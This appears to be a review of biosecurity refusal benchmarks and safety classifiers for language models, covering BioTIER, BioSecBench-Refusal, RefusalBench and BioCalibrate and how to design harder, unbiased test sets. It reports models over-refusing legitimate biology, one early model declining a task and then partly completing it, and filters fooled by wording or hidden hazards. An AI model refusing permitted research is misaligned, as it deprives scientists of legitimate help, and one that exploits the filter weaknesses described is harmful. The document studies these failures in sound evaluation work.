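*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) tests probes on several borrowed datasets. One biology test combines about 7,000 attacks by red-teamers with 11,000 harmless WildChat conversations. Because the two classes came from different sources, a probe could have done well by recognising the style of an attack or the presence of biology. The paper also uses an in-house set of biology conversations that includes both permitted and forbidden content, which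 better tests whether a probe can tell the two apart.

The chemistry data combined positives from red-teaming with negatives from six public datasets, including GPQA and MMLU. Using several sources of negatives makes it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising just one of them. But all the positives came from red-teaming, so a probe could still infer the label from the style of an attack.

He and colleagues found that existing probes often raised false alarms when harmless text contained sensitive biological terms. Adding harmless biology to the training data had not solved the problem. They suspected that the cause was the training rule, which lets a few high-scoring words dominate the result. Their alternative averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token passages, so that one alarming word has less influence. They report that this improved recall by 35.55% at a false-positive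 rate of 1%. The new probe still did worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms, the kind biologists are likely to have.

The comparison with a full classifier depended on the test. He and colleagues used a version of AUC that gives more weight to low false-positive rates. With Llama 3.1 as the underlying model, the scores were:

| Test data | New probe | Fine-tuned classifier |
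|---|---|---|
| Biology | 82.15% | 82.40% |
| Chemistry | 76.33% | 66.39% |
| General high-stakes conversations | 66.50% | 74.00% |

A developer would have chosen the probe after running only the chemistry test, but the classifier after running only the general test.

Liu and colleagues designed ABC-Bench to measure capability, but it has also produced some evidence about safeguards. One of its tasks involves evading DNA suppliers' checks on orders, and the prompt hides this purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it on every attempt, but refusals were rare on a task that involved programming a laboratory robot.

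Results on the third task, designing DNA fragments that a laboratory can join together, are harder to interpret. Three Claude models refused it more than half the time, although the technique is standard in molecular biology. Liu and colleagues suggest restricting the evasion capability for everyone and offering the other two through tiered access. Under that policy, a refusal might be correct for an anonymous user but would be an error for a verified researcher. The published refusal rates also combine blocks by the provider with refusals by the model, so they don't measure how well a classifier performed.

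## Test sets written by experts

Specialists have written two sets of biology items to test what AI systems refuse. Unlike knowledge benchmarks, both come with labels for what a system should block and what it should answer. BioTIER, which SecureBio released in July 2026, consists of requests that a person could type into a chatbot. BioSecBench-Refusal, which appeared in the same month, consists of research tasks for AI agents, with the hazard in each dangerous task hidden in attached data. AI systems appear to block legitimate biology much more often on one set than on the other.

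### Writing the BioTIER prompts

Marshall and colleagues drew up a list of topics before anyone wrote a prompt. They sorted biology into three tiers and divided each tier into themes so they could check whether the prompts covered every theme.

| Tier | Prompts | Themes | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | 17 | Refuse, except for specially vetted biosecurity researchers |
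| Biomedical DURC | 149 | 12 | Refuse for general users, answer for verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | 24 | Answer for everyone |

Ten of the 24 benign themes are "close-to-boundary", meaning they cover sensitive subjects at a harmless level. Examples include how biosafety levels work and how epidemiologists measure the spread of a disease. The other 14 cover ordinary biology, such as immunology and protein engineering. Each benign theme has six prompts.

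The 15 specialists varied the tone, length and directness of the prompts so that a filter could not succeed just by reacting to words such as "weaponization". Some prompts are a single casual sentence, while others have several paragraphs of background.

The team then looked for gaps by having two Gemini models rate every prompt for detail, creativity, practicality and the asker's apparent skill. Where coverage was thin, the specialists wrote more prompts, which went through the same expert review as the rest. Language models therefore had some influence on what the experts wrote about, but the experts wrote the prompts themselves.

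### What counts as a refusal

Marshall and colleagues sent each prompt to each model ten times, each time as a single message. If the provider's filter blocked the request, they recorded a refusal. Otherwise, three language models voted on whether the answer contained the specific information the user had asked for. An answer with a warning still counted as an answer, but general background in place of the requested detail counted as a refusal.

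Grading an answer on its substance is better than searching it for phrases like "I can't help with that". When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model sometimes declined a task and then completed part of it. A grader that looked only for such phrases would have recorded those answers as safe.

The method does not check whether an answer is correct or useful, so a model that confidently gave wrong instructions would score the same as one that gave accurate ones. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper limit on how much dangerous information a model provides.

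The scores also combine the model's own refusals with the provider's filter. OpenAI had switched off its biological filters for the April test, and the early version of GPT-5.5 refused fewer dangerous prompts than GPT-5.4 did with filters on. SecureBio could not draw a clear conclusion about how GPT-5.5 would behave after release.

### Results for 52 models

DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly refused 5.6% of the dangerous prompts, the lowest rate, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%, the highest. Eight Claude models refused more than 90%, but two others, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, refused 41.1% and 28.1%. Marshall and colleagues attribute the difference to Anthropic's decision to put its strongest safeguards on its most capable models. GPT-5 refused 73.4%, and the best open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1%.

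Cautious models generally refused almost all the prompts that permissive models refused, and others too. In a principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a dataset, a model's overall tendency to refuse explained 61% of the variation. This suggests that most of the models rank the prompts in a similar order of danger and differ mainly in where they stop answering.

### Where the cautious models over-refused

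Most models answered nearly all the benign prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, at 76.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7, at 78.7%. The table shows how many benign prompts each of them refused in at least seven of ten attempts.

| | Close to the boundary (60 prompts) | Ordinary biology (84 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 (38%) | 10 (12%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 (35%) | 7 (8%) |

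SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes these refusals as errors of judgement on borderline prompts rather than blanket refusals of biology. The counts partly support this, since both models were more than three times as likely to refuse a borderline prompt as one on ordinary biology. But they still refused about one in ten of the ordinary questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused three of the six prompts on protein engineering.

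### One theme that most models missed

The theme whose name the team withheld has 12 prompts, and 36 of the 52 models answered all of them. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered six, almost half of the 14 dangerous prompts it missed in the whole benchmark.

Marshall and colleagues call the theme a blind spot. Developers may have accidentally left the topic out of their policies, so that neither the training nor the filters cover it. But some developers may have deliberately allowed it, in which case the benchmark is stricter than their policies and the "missed" prompts are not errors under their own rules. The refusal rates are the same in both cases, but a developer can tell which applies to its own product by comparing the prompts with its policy.

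Developers could hardly have found this gap with synthetic items generated from a policy that omitted the topic. An overall score would not have revealed it either, because a model can miss all 12 prompts and still refuse 97% of the full set of 398.

### A possible shortcut in the benign prompts

The benign prompts are generally shorter, less creative and more conceptual than the dangerous ones. Marshall and colleagues say this is mainly because the close-to-boundary themes cover general knowledge about risky subjects. That is a sensible reason, but the form of a prompt still partly predicts its label. A classifier could do fairly well by flagging long, practical requests and passing short, general ones, without detecting dangerous content.

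Some benign prompts counter this shortcut. Those about molecular biology techniques, for example, are detailed and practical. But there are few such prompts, because each benign theme has only six.

In the principal component analysis, the second-largest pattern, which explained 10% of the variation, was associated with how practical a prompt was (r = 0.36). Anthropic's models more often refused conceptual questions as well as practical ones, whereas recent models from OpenAI and Google refused mainly practical ones. A system that refuses mainly practical questions has an advantage on a benign set made up largely of conceptual ones. Its near-perfect score may be weak evidence of how it treats a virologist with a detailed question about a failed experiment.

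A tester can look for the effect by comparing false-positive rates on practical and conceptual negatives, using the practicality ratings in the benchmark's metadata.

### Changes within weeks

Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models in May 2026 and again on 2 July, with the same prompts and the same grading.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused in May | Refused on 2 July | Change in percentage points |
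|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −15 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 0 |

None of Gemini's refusals in May came from a filter in Google's API, the interface through which other programs use the model, but almost all of its refusals in July did. Google had evidently added or strengthened a filter without changing the model's name. The causes of the other two shifts are less clear.

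SecureBio writes that scores change "from one day to the next", but the published evidence is only two measurements, about seven weeks apart, for each of the three models that changed. This is too little to show whether the scores moved suddenly or gradually. Still, a refusal score should be reported with the date of the test, and anyone who compares two products should test them at about the same time.

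For all four models, the share of benign prompts answered changed by no more than about two percentage points between the two runs. Marshall and colleagues take Gemini's improvement as evidence that a company can make a model safer without making it less useful. That is encouraging, but the benign prompts are a weak test of usefulness because so few of them are detailed laboratory questions. If the new filter also blocked harmless questions of that kind, the share answered would barely change.

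### The same benchmark with different graders

Reflection, which developed the open-weight model Beam, ran all 542 prompts on Beam and 12 other open models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam refused 64.6% of the dangerous prompts, the second-highest rate after Muse Glimmer's 77.1%. Beam answered 97.2% of the benign prompts, slightly fewer than any other model.

Among the dangerous prompts, Beam refused 67.3% of the dual-use ones but only 62.9% of the catastrophic ones, which matter more. The gap is small, but a well-calibrated model would refuse the catastrophic prompts more often.

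The report also gives gpt-oss-120b a score of 61.3%, compared with 47.1% in the original study. The model's weights are public and do not change, so the difference of 14 percentage points must come from how the two teams ran and graded the test. Reflection made three attempts per prompt instead of ten and used a different panel of three language models as graders. One of the graders was gpt-oss-120b, so it voted on its own answers.

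This difference is about as large as the changes in GPT-5.5 and Grok between May and July. Those changes are more likely to be real shifts in behaviour, because Marshall and colleagues kept the grading constant. But models scored in different publications can't be reliably ranked against each other. Reflection's scores for Beam and Muse Glimmer are both well above 47.1%, the best open-weight result in July, but at least some of that apparent progress could be due to the graders.

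### Hazards hidden in data

Wintermute and colleagues wanted to test agents, AI models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. Their 14 experts adapted 61 "Routine" tasks from published studies and invented 46 "Red-Team" tasks in which the hazard becomes clear only when the agent analyses an attached file. The cobra toxin task is one of the Routine tasks, and the request to produce an unnamed protein is one of the Red-Team tasks.

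Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 configurations, each combining a model with a harness, the software that gives the model access to files and tools. Each configuration attempted every task three times, for a total of 5,136 runs. About 10% of the runs produced no scorable output. The team counted these as not blocked, so the true refusal rates could be somewhat higher than the published ones.

Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine, legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the dangerous ones. Claude Opus models refused most often on both. Nearly every configuration had a higher refusal rate on the legitimate tasks.

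Most of the refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model examined the data. With GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. These results therefore give more information about filters than BioTIER's combined scores do, but they do not distinguish between input classifiers, output classifiers and probes.

### What the correlation shows

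Across the 16 configurations, those that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more dangerous ones (correlation 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues infer that both kinds of refusal have a single trigger, the wording of the request.

The correlation alone is not good evidence for this. Consider three invented filters that differ in how strict they are:

| | Legitimate tasks refused | Dangerous tasks refused |
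|---|---|---|
| Lenient filter | 5% | 60% |
| Moderate filter | 15% | 75% |
| Strict filter | 25% | 90% |

The correlation here is exactly 1, yet all three filters distinguish well between legitimate and dangerous tasks. Filters with different thresholds tend to show a positive correlation, because a lower threshold catches more tasks of both kinds. The 16 configurations are also not independent, since they involve only ten models from four companies.

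The comparison within each configuration is better evidence. A filter that recognised the hazards would refuse the dangerous tasks more often, and nearly all of these did the reverse. The gap also widened as the biosafety level of the task rose from 1 to 3. This fits the explanation based on wording, because work at higher levels involves more alarming terms, but it also fits a deliberate policy of caution about dangerous organisms.

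The benchmark's design contributes to the reversal. Routine tasks are generally rich in words such as "pathogen", and the experts wrote the dangerous tasks to avoid obvious warning signs. Alarming words are therefore associated with the routine tasks in this set, so a filter that responds to them will do worse than chance, even if they are a useful signal in ordinary traffic. The benchmark shows that such a filter is easy to mislead, but not that it is worse than no filter.

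### Whether more reasoning helps

The team also ran a second version of the tasks, in which the agent judged whether someone should accept the task instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the dangerous tasks in this version, compared with 13% when they had to do the work. Wintermute and colleagues see this as a preliminary sign that agents can find hidden hazards if they have room to reason.

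Judging worked less well on the legitimate tasks. In one configuration, GPT-5.5 rejected 20% of the routine tasks when it acted as a judge, but declined only 4% when asked to do them. Asking the model to look for danger seems to have made it more likely to reject tasks in general. Its accuracy rose by a few percentage points on the dangerous tasks but fell by far more on the legitimate ones. Both estimates are uncertain because the filters blocked so many runs.

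### Why the two benchmarks disagree about over-refusal

GPT-5.5 answered about 98% or more of BioTIER's benign prompts, but OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal. Someone who read only the first result would conclude that over-refusal was almost solved for this model. The results differ for several reasons.

First, the routine tasks are harder negatives. They involve practical work on real data and often mention pathogens or toxins, whereas many of BioTIER's benign prompts are requests for general explanations.

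A filter with a low error rate on single questions can also wrongly block a large share of an agent's longer tasks, because each step is another chance for a mistake. If the filter wrongly blocked 2% of steps, and the errors were independent, it would block at least one step in about 33% of 20-step tasks (1 − 0.98²⁰).

Finally, the two teams have different policies. BioTIER's middle tier covers subjects such as virus engineering, which Marshall and colleagues think a model should discuss only with verified researchers. Some of the routine tasks could fall into that tier, where refusing an anonymous user would be correct.

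### LatchBio's test of six classifiers

LatchBio used part of BioSecBench-Refusal to test classifiers without a model behind them. Of these tests, this one comes closest to measuring a biosecurity classifier directly. The company took 33 dangerous and 40 legitimate tasks, pasted the contents of the data files into the text and gave the result to six open safety classifiers. Each classifier judged every task three times, and the company took the majority verdict.

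LatchBio makes software for biologists and co-wrote the benchmark. It has a commercial interest in the benchmark's reputation and in filters that do not interrupt its customers' work. Few outsiders have the access needed to check the results, but LatchBio's interest is not a reason to dismiss them.

The table compares three of the classifiers with two rules that need no classifier. The counts follow from LatchBio's published rates.

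| | Dangerous tasks caught (of 33) | Legitimate tasks blocked (of 40) | Correct overall (of 73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 25 (76%) | 22 (55%) | 43 (59%) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 8 (24%) | 11 (28%) | 37 (51%) |
| Nemotron (Nvidia) | 3 (9%) | 5 (12%) | 38 (52%) |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 40 (55%) |
| Flag everything | 33 (100%) | 40 (100%) | 33 (45%) |

Llama Guard 4 had the best overall result, but it got only three more tasks right than a rule that flags nothing. With so few tasks, small differences between the classifiers mean little.

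LatchBio's overall score for Nemotron, roughly 28%, appears to be wrong. Nemotron catches 9% of the dangerous tasks and accepts 88% of the legitimate ones, which makes it right about 52% of the time. That is close to chance, so Nemotron is still of almost no use on this test.

Shieldstral, the Mistral classifier, outputs a continuous score, and the user chooses the threshold. Its AUC was 0.41, so it tended to give legitimate tasks higher scores than dangerous ones. LatchBio also reports that Shieldstral's accuracy falls to 0% at the worst threshold. This cannot be overall accuracy, because 0% would require a threshold that flagged every legitimate task and no dangerous one, which is possible only if the AUC is 0.

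33 and 40 tasks are too few to distinguish Shieldstral's AUC of 0.41 with confidence from 0.5, the value expected from guessing. An AUC below 0.5 is also roughly what one would expect from a filter that reacts to wording, given how the experts wrote the tasks. Reversing Shieldstral's scores would raise its AUC on this set to 0.59, but the reversed filter would be unsuitable for use because it would treat harmless language as a warning sign.

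### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Some of the classifiers label the category of harm they detect, and these labels cast doubt on Llama Guard 4's 76% recall. It applied its category for weapons of mass destruction 34 times to legitimate tasks and only three times to dangerous ones. It flagged most of the dangerous tasks under "Code Interpreter Abuse", apparently because they contained scripts or sequence files. Its recall might be much lower on the same tasks without pasted files.

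Many of the legitimate tasks that the classifiers blocked mentioned a disease or a well-known hazard. Five of the six classifiers blocked tasks on a Salmonella genome toolkit and on a genetic method for controlling malaria, and four blocked an Ebola diagnostic test. LatchBio suspects that the names alone triggered the blocks. The pattern fits that explanation, but it is hard to prove without versions of the tasks that leave the names out.

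LatchBio could also read the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard, which was longer when the classifier flagged a task, whether or not the flag was correct. On dangerous tasks, the median length was 343 words when it flagged the task and 141 when it missed it. On legitimate tasks, the median was 321 words when it wrongly flagged the task and 202 when it correctly allowed it.

The classifier WildGuard sometimes gave no verdict on long stretches of DNA code, and instead repeated the same phrase or produced made-up sequences. A developer who plans to filter scientific files should check for this failure before measuring recall.

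### Is it fair to test a text filter on sequence data?

The test can be criticised because these classifiers can only read text. A specialist given several hundred letters of DNA would search a database for similar sequences, because reading the letters would not reveal the hazard. Wintermute and colleagues designed the dangerous tasks to require this kind of analysis. Another criticism is that most of the classifiers are general safety filters. Four of the six used their makers' own categories, and according to LatchBio, only Llama Guard 4's categories explicitly mention biological weapons.

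LatchBio accepts that the tasks are out-of-distribution for some of the classifiers, but argues that they should not be, because many AI companies consider biological weapons a central threat. It also argues that evaluators should test safety classifiers against every kind of threat.

That reply is a persuasive argument about what developers should build, but it does not settle what the scores mean. Low recall here shows that a classifier would not stop a hidden hazard by itself, which is useful to a company that lets agents work on biological data. The classifier might still catch a request that openly asks for help with a weapon. The claim in the title of LatchBio's article, that open-source classifiers do not stop "AI bioweapon generation", is therefore broader than the article's evidence. Running the same six classifiers on BioTIER's prompts, which state what the user wants, would help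 to test the broader claim.

The poor results for gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral are harder to attribute to missing instructions, because LatchBio gave both models a written biosecurity policy that mentioned concealed hazards. The models still lacked the means to identify those hazards.

This test is fairer as a measure of false positives, because a classifier does not need to analyse a sequence to recognise that a diagnostic test for Ebola has a legitimate purpose. A developer might still choose to block some of the routine tasks, but probably not under a label such as "Sexual Content", which one classifier gave to the malaria task.

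### What expert authorship adds

Experts can write items that a developer's own process would be unlikely to produce. The theme that 36 models missed entirely came from specialists who listed the risks without starting from any company's policy. It takes a good deal of biological knowledge to hide a realistic hazard in a sequence file, or to find a published study that makes an alarming request legitimate. Critics can also check the citation attached to each routine task.

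Test sets written by experts in biology can still contain shortcuts. BioTIER and BioSecBench-Refusal were both designed to prevent a classifier from relying on keywords, but in both sets the form of a prompt is still linked to its label. In BioTIER the label is linked to the prompt's length and practicality, and in BioSecBench-Refusal to its vocabulary.

A small group of authors may also leave patterns in the prompts. Each BioTIER author wrote about 36 prompts on average. If one of them wrote mostly dangerous prompts and had a recognisable style, that style would predict the label. The metadata fields that Marshall and colleagues describe include the theme, the organism and the asker's apparent skill, but not the author. An anonymous code for each author would let testers check whether a classifier does better on some people's prompts than on others'.

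Experts who write test questions are not typical attackers. A virologist with a PhD tends to use the correct terms and know which step is difficult, while a novice may ask a vague or mistaken question that is still dangerous to answer. BioTIER varies the apparent skill of the asker for this reason, but specialists wrote all of its novice questions.

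## How to make a test set harder

A test that most classifiers pass cannot show which is best or where each one fails. Evaluators can make a test harder in several ways, but some mainly add bad labels or new shortcuts.

### Useful hardness

A hard test item is useful if labelling it correctly requires understanding what the text asks for. Experts who apply the policy agree on the item's label, but a classifier that relies on names, tone or format gets it wrong. For example, a technician might ask how to make sure everything in a flask is dead before throwing it away. The wording sounds alarming, but the question is about safe disposal of laboratory waste, and few biologists would hesitate to label it benign.

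Items with doubtful labels also lower scores, but they reveal little about a classifier's judgement. If experts are evenly split on 20 of 100 items, the labels for those 20 are effectively random, and even an ideal classifier would score only about 90%. Garbled text lowers scores too, by testing whether a classifier can read damaged input. This is worth testing because attackers do disguise their requests, but it belongs in a separate set with its own score.

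Doubtful labels can affect a filter's settings as well as its score. Mahato chose thresholds for several filters using Bio Over-Refusal, a dataset of biology questions that Kim released in 2026. Mahato cites the dataset with a note that human annotator review is still pending, and treated 181 of its questions as legitimate, following the released labels. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33% of these, while Gemini 3.5 Flash refused none. Until the review is finished, it is hard to know how many of Claude's refusals were mistakes.

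Mahato also repeatedly removed 9 of the 40 most sensitive legitimate questions, as if their labels were too ambiguous to use, and chose the thresholds again each time. The threshold never changed for four of the six combinations of model and filter, but it changed in 42% and 55% of the repeats for the other two. Removing any questions can change a threshold, but this shows how much a threshold can depend on a few debatable items.

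### From hard negatives to matched pairs

Researchers first built large sets of hard negatives for general chatbots. XSTest has 250 hand-written safe prompts, many worded like unsafe ones, and showed that models refuse some plainly harmless requests because of that wording. OR-Bench extended the idea to about 80,000 prompts. According to Weidener and colleagues, OR-Bench tested 32 models and found that those with stronger safety training tended to refuse more harmless requests.

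A test set containing only hard negatives would reward a model that answers everything. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* therefore describes one set of sensitive but benign prompts that a model should answer and another of toxic prompts that it should refuse. FORTRESS, a 2025 benchmark for leading models, also scores risk and over-refusal separately. Kumar's *BioCalibrate* cites its results for DeepSeek-R1, which had an over-refusal score of only 0.06 but an average risk score of 78.05 out of 100, so the over-refusal score alone would be misleading.

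If harmful and harmless test items come from separate sets, they can differ in topic and style, and a classifier can easily use those differences to tell them apart. Matched pairs reduce this problem because the two items in each pair are alike in topic and style but should receive opposite labels. A classifier that recognises only the topic will flag both items or neither, so it will get one of them wrong.

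Each pair has four possible outcomes. The classifier can flag only the positive, which is correct, or only the negative, which reverses the labels. It can also flag both or neither. The flag rate on positives minus the flag rate on negatives, known as Youden's J, then has a simple meaning:

J = (correct pairs − reversed pairs) / all pairs

In Mahato's RefusalBench results for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, the provider refused all 47 dual-use requests and 21 of the 47 benign ones. It therefore got 26 pairs right, refused both requests in 21 pairs and reversed none. J was 26 / 47, or 0.55.

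A high J on a finished product may not come from the filter under test. Mahato added two other filters behind the same model, and the complete systems had a J of 0.51 and 0.55. Both filters looked selective because the provider had refused every dual-use request before it reached them. One filter made no difference to J, and the other slightly reduced it.

### RefusalBench and misleading refusal rates

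RefusalBench extends the matched pair to a triple. Weidener and colleagues wrote templates for protein-design tasks and filled them with targets from two databases: human proteins from Open Targets, which covers possible drug targets, and pathogen proteins and toxins from UniProt. In one triple, the task is to design a protein that binds to a human protein, a tuberculosis protein or a bacterial toxin. The templates produced 47 benign, 47 borderline and 47 dual-use prompts on the same set of tasks.

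In May 2026, they ran the prompts on 19 models, five times each. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | All prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |

Ranking these four models by overall refusal rate reverses their ranking by J. The overall rate counts refusals of both benign and dual-use requests, so a model can rank first by refusing nearly everything, as Kimi did. A low rate isn't a sign of quality either, since Llama 3.3 70B refused 0.1% of all prompts and had a J of 0.004.

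Claude Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on that. Opus 4.7 refused 23 more prompts than Opus 4.5, of which 21 were benign and two were borderline. A developer who looked only at the overall refusal rate would have seen it rise by 16 percentage points and might have mistaken this for better safety.

J gives equal weight to both kinds of error, although a developer may care much more about one. It also depends on the labels, which developers with different policies would dispute.

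Counting refusals also leaves out partial answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17% of the dual-use prompts but gave hedged, incomplete answers to another 64%. Weidener and colleagues did not assess how useful those answers would be to someone with bad intentions, so it is unclear whether the partial answers are closer to refusals or to help.

### BioCalibrate varies the request

The triples in RefusalBench keep the task constant and change the target. BioCalibrate does roughly the opposite: each of its 169 pairs contains a benign and an adversarial query on the same topic. Such pairs can test whether a classifier distinguishes between two requests about the same pathogen, which is closer to the decision a filter has to make for working virologists.

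Kumar built the test set during a three-day hackathon in April 2026. He wrote 30 seed queries by hand, had one language model produce variants, and had another check them. The second model accepted 142 of 176, and Kumar added 27 handwritten pairs. Producing pairs this way takes little work, but the labels have had little expert scrutiny.

The labels have at least one apparent inconsistency. Kumar gives every query one of four risk levels and expects models to refuse all queries at the highest level. But Mahato reports that in 102 of the 104 pairs with opposite expected responses, both queries have the same risk level. If any of these pairs are at the highest level, Kumar's scoring penalises a model for correctly answering the benign query. This makes it difficult to interpret his most alarming result, that the best of eight models refused only 28% of the highest-level queries.

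Kumar also concludes that models respond to a pathogen's notoriety more than to the practical risk. The models refused queries about Ebola more often than queries about influenza A, although he rates the practical risk as 0.2 for Ebola and 0.9 for influenza. The gap in refusals averaged about 0.1 across all models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The conclusion depends on his risk ratings, which no expert panel checked.

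The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Each model's uncertainty interval includes zero. The combined interval excludes zero, but it was calculated as if all 304 results were independent, when they come from only 38 queries put to eight models. If a few of the Ebola queries happened to sound more alarming, all eight models might react to them in the same way.

Even careful experts can write matched pairs in which a single word gives away the label. If they turn each positive into a negative by adding that the work is for a vaccine, the word "vaccine" predicts the label, and a classifier could learn that any request containing it is safe. To prevent this, experts should vary the change from pair to pair and mention vaccines in some of the positives too.

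### Balancing length, tone and vocabulary

Balancing means arranging the items so that a surface feature is equally common among positives and negatives. Length is the easiest feature to balance. In this invented test set, positives tend to be long and negatives short:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Positives | 20 | 80 |
| Negatives before balancing | 80 | 20 |
| Negatives after balancing | 5 | 20 |

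Before balancing for length, a rule that flags every long item has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%. Afterwards, both rates are 80%, so the rule is useless. But balancing by deletion removes three quarters of the test's negatives. If experts have time, they should write more long negatives instead.

*SafeBench-Seq* (Khan, 2025) tests programs that recognise hazardous proteins from their sequences. To stop length from distinguishing the two classes, it sorted 427 toxins into bins by length and matched them with harmless proteins of similar length. A classifier given only the length then had an AUC of 0.50 to 0.55, little or no better than chance.

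Weidener and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in prompt length between their three risk levels. With only 47 prompts at each level, however, their test can detect only large differences. For a significant result, the share of prompts below some length would have to differ by about 28 percentage points between two levels. A length-only classifier, like Khan's, would be a more direct check.

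Positives and negatives should also overlap in tone. If the positives are blunt and the negatives polite, a classifier can do well by detecting politeness. Experts can write some positives in the style of a grant application and some negatives as hurried notes.

Vocabulary matters most in biology because, as LatchBio's test suggested, a classifier can easily use pathogen names as a shortcut. A balanced set would include each name in positives and negatives in similar proportions, so that the name alone did not predict the label.

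#### A keyword-only baseline

To check the balance, a tester can take the same kind of simple program that detects format shortcuts and train it on word counts. An AUC near 0.5 means that individual words are of little use for predicting the label.

The tester should keep both items of a matched pair together, in either the training data or the test data. If the pair is split, a classifier trained on the positive learns to treat the pair's topic words as dangerous and wrongly flags the negative. Its score can then fall below 0.5, which makes the test look harder than it is.

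The choice of keywords also matters. Mahato's filter counts phrases such as requests for step-by-step instructions, not the names of organisms or toxins. On two models whose providers refused none of the RefusalBench prompts, it acted on dual-use prompts only 6.4 percentage points more often than on benign ones. The gap may not be as small for a filter that counts those names.

A filter that recognised names would do far better. The risk levels follow official lists and database tags, so a program with the same information could reproduce them perfectly. An even simpler rule might be enough, because all the benign targets are human proteins and the published benign prompt names the organism as *Homo sapiens*. If the other benign prompts do the same, flagging every prompt without those two words would give a J of 1.

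Weidener and colleagues audited the vocabulary and found no technical keywords that appeared at only one level. But their published dual-use example contains the phrase "select agent", which comes close to stating the label. RefusalBench is still useful for showing how models respond to different targets, but it cannot show that a classifier understands why one request is more dangerous than another.

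The benign prompts show that pathogen names are not the only trigger for refusals. The four Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict the structure of a human protein and 84% of requests to design an enzyme from one, a difference that pathogen names cannot explain. Weidener and colleagues think the models are more cautious about tasks whose results are easier to use, but they acknowledge that certain keywords might also be responsible. Rewording the same requests would help to distinguish these explanations.

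#### The limits of balancing

A tester can check whether a classifier relies on a feature as a shortcut by removing that feature and seeing whether performance falls, but only if the classifier can detect the feature. Khan shuffled the amino acids in each test protein, reported that performance fell and concluded that his classifiers used the order of the amino acids. But most of the features he gave them, such as the protein's length, weight and proportion of each amino acid, stay the same when the order changes, so his explanation is doubtful.

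Some features that predict a label are also part of the reason for it. If a policy forbids practical help but allows general explanations, positives will contain more practical detail. The solution is to add negatives that describe harmless work in as much detail, because making the positives vague could turn them into negatives.

Balancing can also go too far, as in the benchmark by Wintermute and colleagues, where alarming words point towards the wrong answer.

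### Holding out whole topics, agents or authors

Splitting a dataset at random usually puts very similar items in both the training and test sets. The classifier can then do well on the test by recognising items similar to its training examples. A group-wise split prevents this by keeping each group of similar items in one set.

| Group held out | What the test can show |
|---|---|
| Topic | Whether the classifier recognises danger in a subject it was not trained on |
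| Agent | Whether it depends on the names of particular pathogens or toxins |
| Author | Whether it depends on the way certain people write |
| Seed and all its variants | Whether it merely recognises rewritten training examples |

When splitting a dataset, it is easy to overlook that variants of the same seed query can end up in both the training and test sets. If each seed has five variants and a random 80% of all variants go into the training set, each test item has about a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) that at least one of its four siblings is in the training set. Almost all the test items would then be reworded training items.

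Most of BioCalibrate's pairs come from 30 seeds, but Mahato could not find a complete record of which pairs came from which seed. Without one, nobody can keep related pairs together or work out how much independent evidence the 169 pairs provide. Recording each item's seed, topic, agent and author when the item is written takes almost no effort.

#### The parallel in protein screening

Proteins have relatives too. Two toxins from related species may have nearly the same sequence, so a classifier that has seen one will probably recognise the other. Khan dealt with this by grouping the 854 proteins in SafeBench-Seq into 597 clusters, with sequences in different clusters intended to be no more than 40% identical. He put 477 clusters in the training set and 120 in the test set, then compared the results with those from a random split. These are the figures for his best classifier:

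| | Random split | Split by cluster |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.953 | 0.919 |
| Recall at a false-positive rate of about 1% | 26.7% | 12.1% |

The AUC fell by about three points, and Khan's two other classifiers lost about as much. Khan reports a drop of four to eight points in the text, which does not match his results table. Recall fell by more than half, which matters more for a screening program that has to avoid false alarms. That estimate is very uncertain because the test set has only 146 proteins, so a false-positive rate of 1% amounts to about one harmless protein.

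Text has no equally convenient measure of relatedness. Two requests for the same thing can share few words. Before using BioCalibrate, Mahato compared its prompts with those in his earlier studies and found no close matches in wording, but he cautions that this does not prove the topics were different. He recommends that future studies choose thresholds on one set of topics and test on another. Experts can assign the topics by hand, and a program that measures similarity of meaning can suggest pairs of related prompts they have missed.

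#### The limits of group-wise splits

Results can depend heavily on which groups the tester holds out. If a test has only two topics and one is unusually easy, the score will reflect the topics more than the classifier. Holding out each group in turn and reporting the range is safer, but the developer has to retrain the classifier each time.

Groups also overlap. A developer might hold out every item about one virus but train on the same laboratory techniques applied to a close relative. The test would then show whether the classifier can recognize dangerous items without relying on the virus's name, but not whether it can recognize an unfamiliar kind of danger.

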